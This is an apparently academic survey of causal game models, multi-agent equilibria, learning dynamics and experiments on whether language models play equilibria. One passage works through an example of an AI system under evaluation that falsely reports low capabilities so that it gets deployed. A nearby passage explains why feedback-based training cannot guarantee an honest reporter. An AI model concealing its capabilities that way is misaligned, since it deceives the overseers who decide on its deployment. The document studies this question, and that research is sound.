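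Much of the work on causal models of decisions still concerns one agent. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, add decisions that recur over time and limits on an agent's choices, but leave multi-agent equilibria to future work.

### When agents have different models of the game

Hammond and colleagues assume that all agents know the game's true probabilities and payoffs. In practice, an agent may be wrong about the game or about how another agent makes decisions. Its incentives then depend on the game it believes it is playing.

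In *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, Gal and Pfeffer (2008) represent each way of thinking about a situation as a separate multi-agent influence diagram, called a block. Extra chance variables within a block record which block each agent believes each decision is based on. A block may also contain a fixed rule for an agent that follows a habit instead of optimising.

We can apply this to the restaurant game, in which the robot wants to meet the movie star and the star wants to avoid it. (Gal and Pfeffer's example involves two baseball managers, but with the printed payoffs, one manager has the same best choice whatever the other does.) Suppose the star thinks the robot will follow a guidebook to the first restaurant with probability 0.7, and otherwise choose its best response. The star therefore goes to the second restaurant. If the robot understands the star's reasoning, its best response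 is to go there too.

If the robot always chooses its best response, it meets the star every time, although the star expected to avoid it 70% of the time. But the robot may sometimes follow the guidebook instead, so Gal and Pfeffer's equilibrium gives two strategies for each decision, one that would be best for the agent given its beliefs and one that the agent actually follows.

Gal and Pfeffer compute this equilibrium by converting the network into one large multi-agent influence diagram and finding a Nash equilibrium of that diagram. The network therefore has an equilibrium whenever the large diagram has one. With b blocks and n agents, the large diagram is at most b × n times as big as a single block. A Bayesian game, the usual way to represent uncertainty about other players, can be exponentially larger than the network. A program that used such a network beat the top entries in a rock-paper-scissors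 competition without knowing their strategies in advance.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, give a more general account of what agents believe about each other. They define a subjective MAID as a diagram together with each agent's probability distribution over subjective MAIDs. The definition refers to itself, so a short list of subjective MAIDs can represent an endless series of beliefs about beliefs.

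Their example is a test of an AI system whose capabilities are high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The system reports its capabilities, and a human then decides whether to deploy it. The system gets a utility of 1 if the human deploys it and −1 otherwise. The human gets 0 for not deploying it, 1 for deploying it after an honest report and −5 for deploying it after a dishonest one. The human can see the true capabilities, so the system's best policy is to be honest.

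But the system believes that the human sees only the report and wants to avoid deploying a highly capable system. In the game the system believes it is playing, it is an equilibrium for the system always to report low capabilities and for the human to deploy it after such a report. If the system then reports low capabilities when they are high, the human sees that the report is false and does not deploy it.

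Both diagrams contain the path report → deployment → system's payoff, which permits an incentive to influence deployment. The path does not show whether honesty or concealment would help the system do this. To predict which the system will choose, we need to know what it believes about the human's observations and payoffs.

The example needs only two subjective MAIDs. In the first, the game is the real one, the human is certain of this, and the system is certain of the second subjective MAID. In the second, the game is the imagined one and both agents are certain of it. This disagreement is incompatible with a common prior, a single distribution from which both agents derive their beliefs. Most work on incomplete information assumes a common prior, although Foxabbott and colleagues cite a textbook result that beliefs with a common prior make up a set of measure zero among all possible beliefs.

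A Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies still exists if there are finitely many subjective MAIDs, every variable has finitely many values and all agents have perfect recall. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response according to its own beliefs. But the human is certain that the imagined game is not real, so the human's rule for that game doesn't affect the human's expected payoff and can be completely random. The system must then expect the human to act randomly, even though the human would have a clear reason to deploy the system in the imagined game.

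Foxabbott and colleagues therefore propose a different solution for agents whose beliefs about beliefs stop at a finite depth. It starts with a fixed policy at the deepest level and works upwards, calculating one best response at a time. In a version of the example with three levels:

1. The system believes that the human expects honest reports. Such a human would deploy it exactly when it reports low capabilities.
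2. The system's best response is always to report low capabilities.
3. The real human predicts this, sees the true capabilities and deploys the system only if the report is honest.

Each step is a problem for a single agent, so the method need not search for policies that are all best responses to each other. It requires perfect recall and finitely many possible decisions. For each situation they might face, agents must also give positive probability to some game in which it could arise.

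The result can also depend on the policy at the lowest level and on the number of levels. In the restaurant game, adding two levels reverses both the robot's choice and the star's, and the process never reaches the equilibrium.

### Does the diagram assume the goals it should reveal?

All these methods start from utility variables that the modeller has chosen. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that this makes it impossible to measure an agent's goals objectively. One measure they criticise, by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, scores behaviour by how well we can predict it by assuming it maximises a given utility function.

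A mouse that heads for a piece of cheese gets a high score for wanting cheese. But it might want any food, only that piece, or to keep the cheese from another mouse. The score depends on which of these goals the modeller writes down. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the score describes how well a model fits the mouse, not a property of the mouse.

The job-market game has the same problem. A firm that hires everyone may lose 2 on each lazy worker, as in the original game, or gain 1, as in the variant considered earlier. It behaves the same way in both cases despite having different incentives. If hard workers became rare, the firm that loses money on lazy workers would stop hiring, while the other would continue. We cannot work out which payoff function the firm has by watching it in one situation, but we might be able to by changing the share of hard workers.

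Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the problem becomes intractable when agents influence each other. In their example, two mice move simultaneously and each observes the other's move, which creates a cycle in the diagram. But if both move at once, neither can see the other's move before choosing its own. Without those observations, the diagram has no cycle. The mice's decision rules may still depend on each other, but an equilibrium exists because each mouse has only one decision. Finding equilibria is hard in the worst case, but that does not make every interaction intractable.

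Their main objection is harder to answer. They largely accept the reply that assumptions about goals are useful simplifications, provided that researchers state the assumptions clearly and use the measures only in suitable settings.

A stronger reply is that analysts can start from a stated objective, without having to discover the agent's goals, and work out what an agent pursuing that objective would have reason to do. The recommendation system's designers know that they reward clicks, and they can use the diagram to check whether this could encourage the system to change people's opinions. Everitt, Fox and colleagues add in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model, so avoiding such models would leave some questions unanswered.

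This reply works for the objective that designers write down, but a trained system may not pursue it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the example of an AI weather reporter. Its developers can check its answers against measurements such as temperature and rainfall, but they have no measurement of sunshine. The trained agent might report what it believes about the sunshine, or it might report whatever the developers would judge to be true.

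Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is guaranteed to produce the honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Both agents can earn full reward throughout training yet give different answers afterwards. The training objective and the behaviour it produced are therefore not enough to determine which utility variable belongs in a diagram of the trained agent.

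## Do these results hold for AI agents that learn their policies?

The existence theorems apply to trained agents that meet the theorems' memory conditions, but they do not guarantee that training will find an equilibrium. In experiments, language models often fail to play the equilibria of small games, even when they can calculate them.

### One rule for every step

Researchers usually model learning agents with a Markov game, in which the agents move between states over time. At step t, each agent sees the state Sₜ and chooses an action. The state and the actions together determine each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. With two agents, the diagram repeats this pattern at every step:

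- Sₜ has arrows to the actions Aₜ¹ and Aₜ²;
- Sₜ, Aₜ¹ and Aₜ² all have arrows to the rewards Rₜ¹ and Rₜ² and to the next state Sₜ₊₁.

An agent with a stationary policy draws its action from the same probability distribution every time a given state occurs. In the mechanised graph, each agent then has one decision rule with arrows to all its actions. Such an agent is absent-minded by Fox and colleagues' definition. They add that an infinite-horizon Markov game might therefore have no equilibrium in stationary policies.

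That is true only of some Markov games. A. M. Fink proved in 1964 that an equilibrium in stationary policies exists if

- there are finitely many agents, states and actions;
- every agent observes the current state;
- each agent maximises a discounted total, in which a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now, for some γ below 1.

*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) explains that no agent could do better even with a policy that used the whole history of play.

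Absent-mindedness is harmless under these conditions because the same state always has the same future. The absent-minded driver has trouble because two exits look alike but lead to different places. If an agent sees the full state, nothing it has forgotten could help it choose. Once we fix the other agents' stationary policies, each action in each state has a definite value, and a policy is optimal from every state exactly when it uses only the highest-valued actions. An average of two such policies also uses only those actions, so the sets of best responses are convex and Kakutani's theorem applies.

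Without discounting, there may be no stationary equilibrium. Dean Gillette gave an example in 1957, now known as the Big Match. Each day Bob writes down 0 or 1 and Alice guesses which. She wins 1 from him if she is right and nothing if she is wrong. But after the first time she guesses 1, she receives that day's payoff every day from then on, and no later choices matter. Alice wants to maximise her long-run average payoff, and Bob wants to minimise it.

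- If Alice's rule ever guesses 1 with positive probability, Bob can always write 0. Sooner or later she guesses 1 and gets 0 for ever.
- If her rule never guesses 1, Bob can always write 1, and she gets 0 again.

Bob can therefore hold Alice's payoff to 0 whatever stationary policy she uses. Alice can get at least 1/2 against any stationary policy of Bob's by always guessing the number he is more likely to write. So no pair of stationary policies is an equilibrium.

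With discounting, the same game has a stationary equilibrium. Bob tosses a fair coin, and Alice guesses 1 with probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which is 1/101 when γ is 0.99. As γ approaches 1, this probability approaches 0, but Bob can defeat a rule that never guesses 1.

### Agents that see only part of the state

Fink's second condition often fails for trained agents. In the absent-minded pennies game, Bob sees that his coin shows heads but not whether he has already made a decision. We can turn this game into a discounted Markov game by having the players compare coins at a fixed step, with no rewards at any other step. Discounting multiplies every payoff by the same number, so the game still has no equilibrium in policies that use only the current observation.

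A clock would solve Bob's problem here by telling him which decision he was making. But it would not help in forgetful pennies, where he already knows whether he is submitting his move or confirming it. Letting agents use a different rule at each step removes absent-mindedness but not forgetfulness.

An agent that remembers all its observations and actions has perfect recall. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that such histories distinguish the same situations as the information sets of a game tree. But the number of histories grows quickly. With two actions and two observations per step, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, after ten steps. A neural network with limited memory has to compress them, and the guarantee of an equilibrium may fail if it loses relevant information.

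### Copies of one model

Many AI agents are copies of the same trained model, so copies that receive the same input choose each action with the same probability. Whether the copies form a team with imperfect recall depends on their goals and on who can change their behaviour.

Suppose two copies of an AI agent each pick one of two jobs without communicating, and their developer gets 1 if they pick different jobs and 0 otherwise. If the copies receive identical inputs, each picks the first job with the same probability p, and the developer's expected payoff is 2p(1 − p). The maximum is 1/2, at p = 1/2, and any rule without randomness gives 0. This team behaves like an absent-minded agent, because a copy cannot tell which of the two decisions it is making. If the developer numbered the copies, they would have separate decision contexts and could always pick different jobs. The team might still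 be forgetful if the copies could not see each other's observations.

Copies that serve people with different interests are not a team. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. If one developer chose a rule for both copies, under which each cooperated with probability c, each copy would expect

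1 + 3c − c²,

which is highest when c = 1. But if two users each control a copy, either user can gain 2 by telling their own copy to defect, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The model is the same in both cases, but the first has one decision maker and the second has two.

In the second case, agents that share a rule can still be in equilibrium. Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game in which the players' roles are interchangeable has an equilibrium where all players use the same mixed policy.

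### Learning may not lead to an equilibrium

An agent that learns independently treats the other agents as part of its environment. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is correct only while the others keep their policies fixed. If they are learning too, each agent is adapting to behaviour that is about to change.

The game between the robot and the movie star shows what can go wrong. Let u and v be the probabilities that the robot and the star choose the first restaurant, and suppose each agent repeatedly takes a small step of size η in the direction that raises its own payoff:

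u_new = u + η(2v − 1)

v_new = v − η(2u − 1)

The equilibrium is at u = v = 1/2. Each round multiplies the distance from it by √(1 + 4η²), so the agents spiral outwards until a probability reaches 0 or 1. With η = 0.05, the distance grows by about 0.5% per round.

Other learning rules do converge in this game, but Jason Milionis, Christos Papadimitriou, Georgios Piliouras and Kelly Spendlove proved in 2023 that no rule of a broad type converges to an equilibrium in every game. These rules calculate the next profile of mixed policies as a continuous function of the current one and leave every equilibrium unchanged. Without the second condition, a rule could steer everyone towards an equilibrium calculated in advance. For some games, every such rule fails to reach an equilibrium from at least some starting points. The games in this proof have unusual payoffs that a small change could disrupt.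 But for approximate equilibria with a small enough error, the result covers a set of games with positive measure, so it does not depend on a coincidence in the payoffs.

To find where learning does lead, Rashida Hakim, Milionis, Papadimitriou and Piliouras studied sink equilibria in 2024. These are sets of pure profiles that agents cannot leave by switching to better actions one at a time. In the restaurant game, the only sink equilibrium contains all four profiles, because the robot keeps following the star and the star keeps moving away.

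### Hardness in Markov games

The 2023 theorem does not cover rules that search at random or remember past play. Complexity results limit how quickly any learning rule can find an equilibrium, assuming PPAD problems have no fast algorithms.

A coarse correlated equilibrium is easy to compute in a one-shot game, but Daskalakis and colleagues proved in 2022 that finding one in stationary policies for a Markov game is PPAD-hard. If the equilibrium has to hold from every state, the problem is hard even with two agents who take turns, a fixed discount factor and a fixed permitted error. If it only has to hold on average over starting states, the proof for a fixed error also assumes the PCP for PPAD conjecture.

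Coarse correlated equilibria are hard to compute in Markov games where agents take turns. Only one agent's action matters in each state, so a mediator has nothing to correlate there, and the problem becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that turn-taking is not the only cause of hardness. The problem is PPAD-complete even in two-agent games where one agent controls all movement between states, both agents affect the rewards, and each has two actions. In these games, a coarse correlated equilibrium need not reduce to a Nash equilibrium.

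Both papers also give ways to avoid this difficulty. If the policy may change at each step, backward induction finds an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time. For an error of ε, it needs to cover only about ln(1/ε)/(1 − γ) steps, or 460 steps when ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang give an algorithm that learns such a policy without a model of the game, if the agents share a source of randomness. The experience it needs grows polynomially, whereas earlier methods for this kind of policy needed an amount exponential in the number of agents.

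In games where one agent controls all transitions between states, Farina and colleagues note that agents can instead learn a distribution over stationary policies. A shared random seed then picks one policy for each agent at the start. This is efficient because only the controlling agent's policy affects how often each state occurs. That agent's expected payoff is linear in how often it takes each action in each state, and with those frequencies fixed, every other agent's expected payoff is linear in its own policy. The result does not contradict the hardness proof, because the seed can link the agents' behaviour across states, which a single stationary rule for the mediator cannot do.

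### Steering one agent

*A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tested in experiments whether guiding one agent could lead a group to a preferred equilibrium. The guided agent received the team's reward plus a bonus for a secondary goal, such as following a convention. A small added neural network used this goal to produce an extra input for the agent's learning algorithm.

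The researchers chose in advance which agent to guide and used relevance graphs to predict which learning methods would work. Without guidance, the agents' decisions form a cycle in the graph, so they expected independent learners to struggle. They drew the graph with guidance as acyclic and predicted that guidance would improve independent learning.

They tested this on a navigation task with simultaneous moves and on Hanabi, a cooperative card game that has many different equilibria. Each result averaged five training runs with different random seeds. The main comparisons were:

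| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Guided independent learners and agents trained jointly | Similar on the navigation task; similar or better in Hanabi |
| Guiding one agent and guiding all of them | Similar team rewards, but guiding all often failed to achieve the secondary goal |
| The full method and the bonus without the extra network | Both achieved the secondary goal, but the full method earned higher team rewards |

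The method also outperformed two existing ways of giving all the agents extra rewards, called LIIR and LAIES.

These results support the method more strongly than the explanation based on relevance graphs. The guided agent still receives the team's reward, which depends on everyone's actions, so its decision should still rely on the others' decisions under the s-reachability test, and the cycle should remain. The bonus may have helped by making one equilibrium more attractive to learn, without removing the mutual dependence. The Hanabi agents' high scores for following the convention also do not show that they reached an equilibrium, because the scores do not measure whether an agent could gain by deviating.

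### Do language models play equilibria?

Games with known solutions allow a more direct test. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, used a version of matching pennies in which one prize varies. At the highest setting with a base prize of $100, the payoffs to Row and then Column were:

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | $800, $100 | $100, $200 |
| Row plays bottom | $100, $200 | $200, $100 |

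In equilibrium, Row plays top half the time, however large the top-left prize is, because this makes Column indifferent. Column plays left only 1/8 of the time.

Foster tested three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Each decision took place in a new conversation, and the prompts varied the names and order of the actions. When the models reasoned before answering, each of the six played top in at least 95% of its replies at this setting. Human subjects in an earlier experiment did so 96% of the time. An opponent who knew this could always play right and earn at least $195 on average, instead of the $150 expected in equilibrium.

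In many replies, the models calculated the equilibrium correctly but chose one action anyway. In a separate task, Foster told the models what probabilities to use. When the probabilities were unequal, they almost always chose the likelier action. Giving them a random number generator reduced the average error from 16–19 percentage points to 1–3.

The generator helped less in the game, because some models seldom used it. Gemma 4 used it in only 7% of decisions at the two higher prize settings. Even with the generator available, an opponent could earn 4% to 14% more against four of the models than it would in equilibrium. Against Haiku and Luna, the gain was indistinguishable from zero. This weakness may be more serious when a model has many copies, since an opponent who has studied one copy could use what it learned against the others. Foster raises this possibility but does not test opponents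 that adapt.

Frontier models did better in *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), which used computer-generated betting games for two players. For 27 of these games, the researchers could calculate an equilibrium and have models play against it. Over 1,080 matches, the five frontier models broke even on average, and the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal.

A player can break even against an equilibrium strategy without playing one itself. In the restaurant game, for example, the robot meets the star half the time whatever it does, as long as the star tosses a fair coin. The researchers therefore also repeated identical prompts ten times in situations where the equilibrium randomises. GPT-6 Astra gave more than one answer in only 9% of these situations. Yet an opponent could exploit this for only about 0.02 chips per deal, if Astra's other moves followed the equilibrium.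 One likely reason is that the cards are random and hidden, so a player whose actions depend on its cards is hard to predict even if it never randomises.

An equilibrium strategy can also do poorly against opponents who do not play one. In one three-card game, the equilibrium strategy sometimes bluffs with the lowest card. Astra lost six chips each time it bluffed against Llama 3.3 70B, which called every time.

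*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) studied four older open-weight models over 50 rounds of several games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the three larger models cooperated in every round when asked for an immediate answer, even though the prompt named mutual defection as the equilibrium. Llama-3-8B almost always defected, and pairing it with a larger model caused that model's cooperation to collapse.

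Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium of a repeated game with these payoffs if the players do not know when the game will end and each round is followed by another with probability at least 1/2. But the larger models no longer cooperated constantly when the researchers replaced the words "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral labels. An influence diagram of the game would be identical under both sets of labels, so no one could have predicted the change from it.

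In 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels, the best of these models, Qwen2.5-72B, came close to an exact equilibrium in 42% of games, while Llama-3-70B never did. Matching the equilibrium frequencies did not always mean playing well. In some runs of matching pennies, both players alternated between heads and tails, so each chose heads half the time, but the same player won every round.

### Are weaker equilibria good enough?

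These results may matter less if predictions need only an approximate equilibrium. That seems reasonable for predicting frontier models' payoffs in the betting games, but less so for predicting their behaviour, since Astra earned almost the equilibrium payoff while almost never randomising. In matching pennies without a random number generator, even payoffs were far from equilibrium. The larger the error we permit, the more profiles count as approximate equilibria, so fewer claims about incentives hold in all of them.

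Correlated equilibria are better justified for agents that keep learning with low regret. Garrido-Merchán cautions that many learning methods reach only coarse correlated equilibria, although people often say they reach ordinary ones. Either kind describes only average play, which can differ greatly from the policy that developers deploy. In the restaurant game, the learners' average behaviour can stay close to a fair coin flip while their current policies almost always choose one restaurant. Foster's models did not learn between decisions, so results about regret give no reason to expect them to reach any kind of equilibrium.

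Developers can test the prediction for a particular group of trained agents by holding all but one agent fixed and searching for a policy that gives that agent more utility. Any improvement they find shows that the group is at least that far from a Nash equilibrium. Finding no improvement is weaker evidence, because the search may have missed a better policy.
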